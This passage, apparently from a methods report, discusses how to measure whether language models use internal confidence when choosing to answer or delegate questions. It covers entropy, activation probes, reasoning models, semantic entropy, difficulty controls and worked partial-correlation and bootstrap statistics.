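Stated confidence is available from any model, but it is a poor proxy here because ratings and delegation choices both depend partly on how hard a question looks. They could therefore correlate even if neither drew on the model's internal state. A common variant shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found that when the model did not reason first, the variant ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less well than the answer's own probability did on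 three of four datasets. The variant also needs token probabilities, as entropy does, so it has little advantage over entropy.

### Reading confidence from the activations

If a model's parameters are public, an experimenter can train a probe on its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The experimenter labels a set of answers as right or wrong, and the probe learns to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using only the activations.

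*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. In the four models used to compare methods, token entropy was at chance (0.51 to 0.52), because a model that has learned a misconception gives it high probability. The probes' advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B on three standard datasets, the yes-or-no check on its own answers reached 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a simple classifier trained on the activations.

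Probes are less suitable as a confidence proxy than these figures suggest. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other datasets, and sometimes worse (average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66). Training on several datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. The researchers also recorded activations while the models processed answers supplied to them, whereas a delegation test concerns answers the model would produce itself.

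A probe finds whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the model uses that information. If the probe's output doesn't predict the model's delegation choices, the model might not be using the information, or the probe might have picked up something unrelated to the model's confidence. A probe is therefore most useful alongside entropy, because the evidence for an internal signal is stronger if both predict the choices.

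### Reasoning models

Entropy often fails for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ackerman found that models tended to do worse on the entropy-based coefficient in thinking mode. Even at temperature 1, their answers had very low entropy, which left little variation to correlate with their choices. He points out that the models may still have had a confidence signal earlier, but settled on an answer by the time they wrote the final token.

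Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how reasoning affects confidence in seven models, using more than 15,000 questions. Each model answered once with only a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and raised it more when that option was wrong. Changed answers do not explain the increase, because on questions where Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option both times, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy still grew from 6 to 21 percentage points.

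Welch and colleagues, who studied models that answer questions about images, offer an explanation. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the answer begins, so the model can easily predict the answer from the text just before it, whether or not the answer is correct. To test this, they took 3,900 cases in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. The rank correlation between that probability and correctness rose from 0.115 to 0.378, almost exactly the 0.375 found without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.161.

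The remedy is to sample the whole process several times, reasoning included, and see how often the answers agree. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for a particular chain of reasoning and $a$ for an answer. Then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The entropy at the final token is computed from $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $x$ and a single chain of reasoning $r$. Agreement between runs estimates $P(a \mid x)$, which averages over chains of reasoning. Suppose seven runs out of ten end with a probability of 0.99 on Jupiter and three end with 0.99 on Saturn. The model looks certain in each run, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits, but the entropy of the ten answers is 0.88 bits.

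In Welch and colleagues' tests, agreement was a much better measure than token entropy for a model that reasons before answering. They gave visual maths problems to this model and to an ordinary version of the same 8-billion-parameter model. When confidence was measured by token entropy, its rank correlation with correctness fell from 0.262 in the ordinary version to −0.084 in the reasoning one. When it was measured by agreement among ten samples, the correlation rose from 0.261 to 0.634. The exception was identifying pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy and agreement also became less informative.

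Other researchers have looked for confidence earlier in the reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut chains of reasoning short at several points and asked for an immediate answer. Entropy fell along the chain and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the size of the fall had almost no relation to correctness, but that a fall at every step was a useful sign of a right answer. In *Don't Blink* (2026), another study of models that process images, entropy averaged over the whole response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while entropy at the answer alone was unreliable.

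Averages over the whole response have their own problems. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that on maths problems these averages missed the true accuracy by a mean of 33 to 42 percentage points. Counting the tokens on which a second model strongly disagreed reduced the error to 13 points, but that count measures disagreement between models, so it is a poor proxy for one model's own confidence. Using stated confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that more reasoning made models' stated confidence less accurate on questions they got wrong, with the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini rising by seven percentage points.

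Agreement between complete runs is probably the best current measure of confidence for reasoning models, although it multiplies the compute needed for the baseline test. Whichever measure is used, the model should reason in both phases or in neither. Otherwise the measure reflects its confidence under different conditions from those in which it makes its choices.

### Short answers and semantic entropy

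Ackerman gives no entropy-based results for his two short-answer sets, because a free-text answer has no fixed list of options over which to calculate entropy. Token probabilities still carry some information. When Grok 3 delegated a SimpleQA question, it sometimes mentioned the answer it would have given. This matched its baseline answer more often when the tokens of the baseline answer had a higher average log probability.

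But token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. They can also hide uncertainty about the facts. According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model can be confident of each token it writes and still be unsure of the whole answer.

Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring uncertainty over meanings:

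1. The experimenter samples several answers to the same question.
2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. In the standard version, two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The experimenter adds up the probability of each group and calculates the entropy over the groups.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the share of samples in each group can replace the token probabilities in the last step, so the method also works for models that do not return these probabilities. A newer variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), does not need the model that checks implications, because it groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

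The number of samples limits how finely the measure can distinguish between questions. With five samples, the measure ranges from 0 to 2.32 bits but can take only seven values when calculated from the share of samples in each group. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time will look completely certain in 59% of sets of five samples.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question and had a language model group them. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Their datasets included SimpleQA, the source of Ackerman's factual questions. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whatever their size. Models trained further as assistants were often overconfident. Delegation tests mostly use assistants, so this overconfidence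 is a reason for caution. It doesn't rule the method out, because such tests depend more on discrimination than on calibration.

Semantic entropy also does not detect confident errors. Cho and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. This would be a serious fault in a tool for catching false statements, but it is acceptable for the entropy-based coefficient, which is meant to measure how settled the model's answer is, not whether it is true.

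Semantic entropy could therefore fill the gap in Ackerman's results, at least for SimpleQA. With 50 samples for each of 500 questions, the baseline test would take 25,000 answers per model instead of 500. The experimenter would also need to check a sample of the groupings by hand, because the tested model would look less certain than it was if the grouping model put answers with the same meaning in different groups. GPSA, the short-answer science set, would be harder because its answers are often much longer, sometimes with a full calculation, and two answers can use the same method but reach different results. For those questions, the experimenter should probably ask the model to end with a short final answer, and group only those final answers.

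## Controlling for visible signs of a question's difficulty

Instead of using its confidence, a model might judge how hard a question looks and do what a typical respondent would, answering the easy-looking questions and delegating the rest. Entropy and delegation would still correlate, as in the earlier example of questions with formulas. Ackerman describes such imitation as a propensity to "play a part", and he used statistical controls to separate it from introspection.

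The question alone can reveal a lot about whether a model will get it right. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters, to convert the questions from six datasets into embeddings, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.83, even though sBERT stores very few facts and had no access to Llama's internal state. The AUC was highest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama did very well in some subjects and very badly in others, so the classifier could often predict whether Llama would be correct by recognising the subject.

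Models also seem to share an impression of which questions are hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The researchers then asked one or two models per benchmark 20 times whether they could answer each question. The average judgement of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgements did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the AUC was 0.750 for the group's judgement and 0.622 for Haiku's own.

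That result is about stated confidence. How hard a question looks affects stated confidence more than it affects choices in the Delegate Game, so the result is weaker evidence for the rival account of delegation.

### Ackerman's controls

Ackerman's controls were the descriptions that came with each set of questions and two features of the text that he had picked in advance as likely signs of difficulty. For some models he added the model's own estimate of difficulty.

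| Control | Science questions | Factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject or topic | Yes | Yes |
| Human-rated difficulty | Yes | No |
| Answer type (such as a person or a number) | No | Yes |
| Length of the question | Yes | Yes |
| Share of non-alphabetic characters | Yes | Yes |
| Model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get it right | If the model has token probabilities | If the model has token probabilities |

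The last control is meant to catch signs of difficulty that the others miss, such as an obscure name. In a separate prompt, the model sees the question and picks one of seven ranges for the percentage of college-educated people who would get it right: under 5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or over 80%. Ackerman took the midpoint of each range and averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave to each range's letter. Suppose a model puts 0.1 on 10–20%, 0.5 on 20–40%, 0.3 on 40–60% and 0.1 on 60–80%. Its estimate is

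$$0.1 \times 15 + 0.5 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 70 = 38.5\%$$

Using only its most probable letter would have given 30%, the same as for every other question in that range. The weighted average can differ between those questions, so it can remove more of the effect of apparent difficulty.

The analysis lacks this control for models that return no probabilities, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Their coefficients may therefore still include some of the effect of apparent difficulty that the analysis removed for GPT-4.1 or Grok 3, which makes comparisons between the two groups unreliable. An experimenter could supply the missing control by asking for the range many times at temperature 1 and averaging the midpoints of the replies.

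### What the cues do to the choices

Models often respond to the wrong cues. Ackerman used the questions' descriptions to predict delegation. For nearly 30% of the features that were statistically significant predictors for some model on some question set, models delegated more of the questions on which they were *more* accurate. Several models, for example, were more likely to delegate factual questions with a numeric answer, although they had done better than average on those questions in the baseline test.

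His first report has similar cases. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to delegate questions whose answer was a person, although its accuracy on them was about average. Question length also affected this model's choices but was unrelated to its accuracy. One model delegated more of the science questions that people had rated as difficult, even though its accuracy was the same at every difficulty rating.

These mistakes fit the rival account well. Exact numbers are hard for people to remember, so a model imitating a person would hand those questions over. A model that used its own internal state, or that had learned from experience which topics it was bad at, would not be expected to do so.

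Cues that point the wrong way can also hide introspection. With a single control $z$, the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Let $x$ be correctness in the baseline test, $y$ the choice to answer, and $z$ whether the answer is a number. Suppose a model is more often right on numeric questions ($r_{xz} = 0.2$) but less willing to answer them ($r_{yz} = -0.3$), and that the raw correlation between being right and answering is 0.10. The product $r_{xz}r_{yz}$ is then negative, so subtracting it in the numerator gives a partial correlation of 0.17, higher than the raw one. Controls can therefore raise a coefficient as well as lower it, and a rise is not a sign of a mistake in the analysis.

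Ackerman also measured how strongly all the cues together, including the model's difficulty estimate, correlated with the choice after controlling for correctness or entropy. This joint correlation was often at least as high as the correlation between confidence and the choice. The comparison favours the cues somewhat, because a joint correlation can't be negative and every extra cue tends to raise it. Without a correction for the number of variables, fifteen random variables would have a joint correlation of about 0.18 with the choices on 447 questions. Even so, the misused cues show that visible features affect the models' choices, so experimenters have to account for these features.

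### Controls that remove too little

If the experimenter leaves out an important cue to a question's difficulty, or measures it badly, part of that cue's effect stays in the coefficient and can be mistaken for introspection.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise with the temperature, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowers the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt lowers it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, so 40% of their variance reflected the temperature and the rest was noise. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they found a spurious relationship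 92% of the time.

The same can happen in a delegation test. Suppose the true apparent difficulty of a question correlates 0.6 with both entropy and delegation, and the model does not use its confidence. Entropy and delegation then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, entirely because of difficulty. Controlling for a perfect measure of difficulty would reduce this correlation to zero, but the experimenter has only an estimate with a reliability of 0.5.

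1. The estimate correlates with true difficulty at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$.
2. It therefore correlates with entropy, and with delegation, at 0.6 × 0.71 ≈ 0.42.
3. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.36 - 0.42^2}{1 - 0.42^2} \approx \frac{0.36 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} \approx 0.22$$

More than half of the original correlation is left, although the model did no introspection at all. For comparison, the highest correctness-based coefficient that Ackerman found for any model was 0.3. The spurious remainder shrinks slowly as the control improves:

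| Reliability of the control | Partial correlation left |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (useless) | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 |

Psychologists usually regard a reliability of 0.8 as acceptable. Even at that reliability, the test in this example would give a significant result more than half the time with 447 questions.

Using more questions makes this worse because it narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 300 observations and a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate is 19% instead of the nominal 5%. With 30,000 observations it is 76%, even though the correlations are only half as strong. They also found that error rates are highest when reliability is moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. This is because they assumed that the predictor of interest was as noisy as the control,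 so at very low reliability no effect was detectable. If only the control is noisy, as in the table above, the problem is worst when the control is useless.

The reliability of a model's difficulty estimates is hard to determine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. The rank correlation between the ratings and the students' results averaged only 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT maths. If difficulty for students were the confounder, such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.08, and controlling for them would reduce the 0.36 in the example only to 0.34.

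But the rival account is about how hard a question looks to the model, which may differ from how hard students find it. Li and colleagues found that the models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results, which suggests that models share a stable impression of difficulty. The estimates probably measure that impression much better than students' results, although the study doesn't show how much better.

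One remedy is to ask for the estimate in several wordings and average the answers. Averaging four estimates, each with a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors, would raise the reliability to 0.8 and reduce the spurious 0.22 to 0.10. A single model's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

Another is to calculate how bad the control would have to be to explain the result. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. With only one control, a simpler calculation is enough. Noise could explain the entire coefficient if the reliability of the control is

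$$\frac{r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{r_{xy}}$$

In the example above, this is 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5, the true reliability. Suppose instead that entropy and delegation correlate at 0.40, and the difficulty estimate correlates with each of them at 0.30. The threshold is then 0.09 / 0.40, or about 0.23. Noise in the difficulty estimate could account for the whole result only if it made up more than three quarters of the estimate's variance. An experimenter can roughly gauge the actual reliability from how well the answers to different wordings agree, but this figure will be too high if the model makes the same mistakes every time.

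### Controls that remove too much

The opposite error is to control for something that depends on the model's confidence. When a model estimates how many college-educated people would know an answer, it may start from whether it knows the answer itself, as people often do. The estimate would then reflect some of the internal signal the experimenter wants to detect, so controlling for it would remove real evidence of introspection.

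Suppose that visible cues play no part, and that a single internal confidence signal produces all the correlations among entropy, delegation and the model's difficulty estimate. If the signal correlates 0.7 with entropy, 0.6 with delegation and 0.7 with the difficulty estimate, entropy and delegation will correlate at 0.42, entirely because of the signal. Controlling for the difficulty estimate would still reduce that correlation to 0.27.

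If the common factor were apparent difficulty instead, the raw correlation would still be 0.42 and the partial correlation 0.27, but the correct coefficient would be zero. So 0.27 is too low in one case and too high in the other. The experimenter can't tell from these correlations alone which case applies, and needs other evidence about what the difficulty estimate measures.

Some evidence suggests that models represent how hard a question is for people separately from their own chances of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of models that had read a question but not yet begun to answer. Probes predicting how hard people found the questions reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true values, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for probes predicting the model's own success rate. The two kinds of difficulty also carried different information,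 so a model could in principle estimate what other people know without drawing on its own confidence. However, the study doesn't show that models do this when asked.

Li and colleagues also report that models' difficulty ratings predicted their own mistakes barely better than chance. Ratings that depended heavily on confidence should have predicted mistakes better, since confidence is usually at least somewhat related to correctness. However, the models saw the correct answer while rating each question, which could have hidden uncertainty they would otherwise have had. Ackerman's prompt doesn't supply the answer, so this result may not apply to ratings made with it.

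The difficulty estimate probably removes some real signal, but not most of it. Getting the estimate from a different model reduces this problem, because that model has no access to the first model's internal state. Models tend to agree about which questions are difficult, so the second model's estimate should still capture much of the same impression of difficulty. Human ratings, topic and question length are even safer controls because they don't come from a model.

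These controls can also remove part of the real effect. A model that uses its confidence to make choices will usually be less confident on questions that are difficult for everyone, and the controls remove the part of its confidence that coincides with visible difficulty. The remaining correlation is evidence of a signal beyond those cues, but it may understate how much the model relies on its confidence.

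### Using an outside model

A stricter approach compares the model with another model that sees the same input. Two earlier papers built this comparison into their definitions of introspection. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, would not report that fact. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) required a model's responses to predict its own internal probabilities better than another model with nearly identical knowledge would.

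Ackerman made this kind of comparison for Sonnet 3.5 in the version of the game with marked answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed, yes or no, whether Sonnet would get each question right, and these guesses helped predict which questions Sonnet delegated. Adding Sonnet's baseline correctness to the guesses and surface cues still improved the prediction significantly (chi-squared = 16.88, P < 0.001).

This is good evidence that the guesses and the listed cues did not explain everything. However, a yes-or-no guess is a coarse measure, so controlling for it can leave the kind of false remainder described above. Gemini also predicted whether Sonnet would be *right*, not whether it would delegate, and the misused cues show that these can be quite different. A stronger control would use the outside model's estimate of the probability that the player will delegate. The result also did not hold in every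 case. In the version without marked answers, Sonnet's coefficient on the factual questions did not survive the controls for surface cues. Grok 3's entropy strongly predicted its delegations on its own, but that relationship did not survive these controls either.

Using an outside model to control for difficulty can also remove too much, because models tend to know the same things. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer correctly. The classifiers used either the model's own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so the other model's activations could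 predict the first model's success by reflecting whether the other model itself knew the answer.

To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues tested the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a sign that the other model knows the answer no longer helps, because it means the target answered wrongly. They did not retrain the classifiers on this subset, since a classifier could then have learned to reverse the other model's result. The target's own activations now had a consistent advantage on factual questions but none in maths. The advantage was small. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC on two of the three factual datasets, averaged over layers, and less consistent on the third.

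A delegation test can borrow this method. The experimenter gives the baseline test to a second model of similar ability and computes the correctness-based coefficient only on questions that exactly one of the models got right. If the first model still tends to answer the questions it alone got right, general difficulty is a much less likely explanation. If 20% of 500 questions qualify, the sample shrinks to 100 and the standard error of the coefficient rises from about 0.045 to 0.10. Matching the original precision would take about 2,500 questions.

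The study also gives a reason to analyse factual and reasoning questions separately. If other models can predict a model's success in maths as well as the model itself can, controlling for their predictions could remove most of the coefficient on reasoning questions, even for a model that does use its confidence. A low coefficient on those questions would therefore be hard to interpret.

### Adding the controls in steps

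Some controls remove too little and others too much, so a single adjusted coefficient can be misleading. It is better to add the controls in stages and report the coefficient after each stage.

| Step | Controls added | Likely reasons for a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | |
| 2 | Topic, answer type, human-rated difficulty, length, non-alphabetic characters | Choices follow the listed cues |
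| 3 | Text embeddings | Choices follow other features of the wording |
| 4 | The model's own difficulty estimate | Choices follow apparent difficulty, or the estimate contains the model's confidence |
| 5 | An outside model's prediction | Choices follow signs that another model can read, or the two models know the same things |

Embeddings are useful in the third step because nobody can list every cue in advance. Seo and colleagues tried to remove the obvious cues from their datasets. In ParaRel, they tested the classifier only on subjects it had not seen in training, and its AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. In Mintaka, another set of factual questions, they also removed questions with only two possible answers, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Topic and question type therefore accounted for much of what the embeddings could predict, but something in the wording still helped the classifier.

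An embedding usually contains hundreds of numbers, too many to use directly as controls. With 384 controls and 447 questions, the standard error of a partial correlation would be about 0.13, compared with 0.05 without controls. The usual solution is to compress the embeddings into a few principal components, the combinations of these numbers that capture most of the variation between questions. Kumaran and colleagues used ten components for 1,000 questions, along with a score for how well retrieved text matched each question. An alternative is to train a classifier to predict the model's choices from the embeddings and use its predictions as one control. The classifier's prediction for each question should come from training only on the other questions, because otherwise it could memorise the choices.

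Suppose the coefficient goes from 0.40 to 0.35 to 0.33 over the first three steps, then drops to 0.15 when the experimenter adds the model's difficulty estimate. The listed cues and the wording explain little, so the interpretation depends on what the estimate measures. To test this, the experimenter could replace it with another model's estimate. If the coefficient stays near 0.33, the first model's estimate probably contained some of its own confidence. If it falls to about 0.15, apparent difficulty is the more likely explanation, although shared knowledge could also contribute. A drop from 0.40 to 0.05 at the second step would be much easier to interpret, because topic and length can't contain the model's confidence.

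The order of the steps affects how much the coefficient falls at each one, since the controls overlap. If a question's length and the model's difficulty estimate carry the same information, whichever is added first will seem to matter more. The experimenter should therefore fix the list of controls and their order before seeing any coefficients, and use the same questions at every step. To compare models, the experimenter should use the last step available for all of them, so that a model without token probabilities doesn't look more introspective merely because its analysis had fewer controls.

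## Computing the coefficient: a worked example

Suppose a model takes the baseline test on 447 multiple-choice questions and then plays the Delegate Game on the same questions. (All the data in this example are invented.) For each question, the experimenter has the model's answer entropy, its choice, and one control, the model's own difficulty estimate (coded so that higher means harder). The three quantities correlate as follows:

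| Pair | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy and delegation | 0.40 |
| Entropy and difficulty | 0.50 |
| Delegation and difficulty | 0.45 |

With these values, the earlier formula for one control gives

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.50 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.45^2)}} = \frac{0.175}{0.773} \approx 0.23$$

So the entropy-based coefficient is 0.23, compared with a raw correlation of 0.40.

### The residual method

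A single question shows where the formula comes from. We first rescale difficulty, entropy and delegation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a question one standard deviation harder than average, the best linear prediction from difficulty is then 0.50 for entropy and 0.45 for delegation. If the question's actual entropy is 1.20, its entropy residual is 0.70. If the model delegates half of all questions, a delegated question scores 1 on the rescaled delegation measure and an answered one scores −1.

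The model was less confident than this question's difficulty would suggest. If it delegated the question, the residual for delegation is 0.55, so the product of the two residuals is positive (0.39) and raises the coefficient. If it answered, the residual for delegation is −1.45, so the product is negative (−1.02) and lowers the coefficient. The average product over all 447 questions is 0.175, which is the numerator of the formula. The denominator is the product of the two residuals' standard deviations, 0.87 and 0.89.

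The same method works with any number of controls:

1. Make a table with one row per question, containing the confidence proxy, the choice and all the controls. Leave out questions without a usable baseline answer.
2. Turn each control that consists of categories into 0/1 columns, one fewer than the number of categories. Biology, chemistry and physics need two columns.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the proxy from all the controls, and keep the residuals.
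4. Do the same for the choice.
5. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

A common mistake is to compute residuals for the proxy but not for the choice. This gives the semipartial correlation, which is never further from zero than the partial correlation and is 0.20 in this example.

There is also a shortcut for anyone who has already fitted a linear regression of the choice on the proxy and the controls together. If $t$ is the t-statistic for the proxy, $n$ the number of questions and $k$ the number of control columns, the partial correlation is

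$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - k - 2}}$$

In the example $t$ is 4.9, which again gives 0.23.

### Keeping the sign straight

Entropy is high when a model is unsure, whereas correctness and top-token probability tend to be high when it is sure. The experimenter should therefore code delegating as 1 when the proxy is entropy, and answering as 1 when it is correctness or top-token probability. A positive coefficient then means the model tends to answer when it is confident and delegate when it is unsure. The coding of the controls doesn't affect the coefficient.

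Reversing the coding changes only the sign of the coefficient, but this can easily confuse a reader. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman's second report, describes two measures as positively related but gives their correlation as about −0.44, presumably because one of them was scored in reverse.

### Intervals and sample size

A different set of 447 questions would have given a somewhat different coefficient. The usual way to estimate how different is to convert the coefficient to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

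$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - k - 3}}$$

For a coefficient of 0.23 (0.226 before rounding), $z$ is 0.230. With 447 questions and one control, its standard error is 0.0475. The 95% interval for $z$ extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.137 to 0.323. Converting these limits back gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.31 for the coefficient.

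The same standard error determines how small a coefficient the experiment can detect. For the experiment to give a significant result four times in five, the true value of $z$ must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.13.

| Questions | 95% interval around 0.23 | Smallest coefficient detected four times in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.28 |
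| 250 | 0.10 to 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 447 | 0.14 to 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

With 447 questions, going from one control column to 15 widens the interval by less than 2%. Halving the smallest detectable coefficient takes about four times as many questions.

Psychologists often use fewer trials. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large human datasets and recommended at least 100 trials per person. When he scored each person's odd and even trials separately, the two scores correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials and 0.42 with 50. So 100 trials may be enough to rank people who differ a lot, but not to establish that a language model's coefficient is 0.1 rather than zero.

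### The bootstrap

Ackerman computed his intervals by bootstrap resampling, which doesn't need a formula for the standard error:

1. Draw 447 questions at random from the 447, with replacement, so that some appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole calculation on this sample, including both regressions.
3. Do this several thousand times.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the coefficients as the ends of the 95% interval.

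Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the ordinary formula works well, but makes an exception for complicated estimators and sampling schemes. A partial correlation with a yes-or-no choice probably qualifies, because the formula above assumes roughly normal data. The formula and the bootstrap should give similar intervals when there are several hundred questions and the model delegates a fair share of them, but the bootstrap is safer if the model delegates only 5%.

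The experimenter has to resample whole questions. If the data include several runs or wordings of the same question, all of its rows should enter or leave the sample together, because they are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps paraphrases of a question together in this way. If an experimenter plays the game twice on the same 447 questions and the model makes identical choices both times, the second run adds no information, but treating the data as 894 separate questions would shrink the standard error by about 30%. Miller gives a more extreme example from ordinary evaluations, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

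The experimenter has to rerun the game with other wordings and other sets of 50 examples to find out how much the result depends on the prompt, because a bootstrap over questions can't show this.

### From accuracy lift to partial correlation

Ackerman went through several statistics before he settled on partial correlation. To compare them, take another invented model, which got half of 400 questions right in the baseline test and then made these choices:

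| Baseline answer | Delegated | Answered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right | 70 | 130 | 200 |

His first reports used accuracy lift, which is the model's accuracy on the questions it answers in the game minus its baseline accuracy on all the questions. If the model above gives the same answers in the game as before, it gets 130 out of 210 right, or 62%, so the lift is 12 percentage points.

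Answering bias distorts this measure badly. Suppose the model delegated only 20 questions, all of which it had got wrong. It would get 200 of the remaining 380 right, a lift of less than three points. If it instead answered only 20 questions, all of which it had got right, the lift would be 50 points. The choices are equally informative in both cases, but the model is reluctant to delegate in the first and reluctant to answer in the second.

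The lift can also disappear because the model changes its answers in the game. Suppose that 25 of the 130 right answers in the table become wrong and no wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy on the answered questions is then 105 out of 210, the same as the baseline rate, so there is no lift even though the model delegated the same questions. In the second report, DeepSeek Chat did worse because it changed too many right answers to wrong ones, and GPT-4o did worse because it answered too often.

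Ackerman therefore turned to the Matthews correlation between the choice and baseline correctness. It uses the delegated questions as well as the answered ones, and ignores what the model answers in the game:

$$\frac{130 \times 120 - 80 \times 70}{\sqrt{200 \times 200 \times 190 \times 210}} = 0.25$$

The two lopsided models, with lifts of 3 and 50 points, both have a Matthews correlation of 0.23. This is an improvement, but a lopsided delegation rate still keeps the value low, as with the earlier model that abstained on only 40 questions.

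*Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* explains that the Matthews correlation between two yes-or-no variables is their Pearson correlation when both are coded as zeros and ones. The correctness-based coefficient is therefore a Matthews correlation with controls added.

The lack of controls was the main weakness of the Matthews correlation. Suppose that half of the 400 questions look hard and half look easy, and that the model delegated them as follows:

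| Questions | Delegated when wrong | Delegated when right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look hard | 87 of 130 (67%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| Look easy | 33 of 70 (47%) | 37 of 130 (28%) |

The totals are the same as before, so the Matthews correlation is still 0.25. But the model does better on easy-looking questions and also answers more of them. Controlling for how hard a question looks lowers the correlation to 0.19.

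The second report added controls with logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of delegating:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{delegate})}{1 - P(\text{delegate})} = a + b \times \text{wrong} + c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Here "wrong" is 1 if the baseline answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and the $z$'s are the controls. Raising $e$ to the power $b$ gives the odds ratio. Without controls, the odds of delegating are 120 to 80 for wrong answers and 70 to 130 for right ones, so the odds ratio is

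$$\frac{120 / 80}{70 / 130} \approx 2.8$$

With the control for visible difficulty, it is about 2.3.

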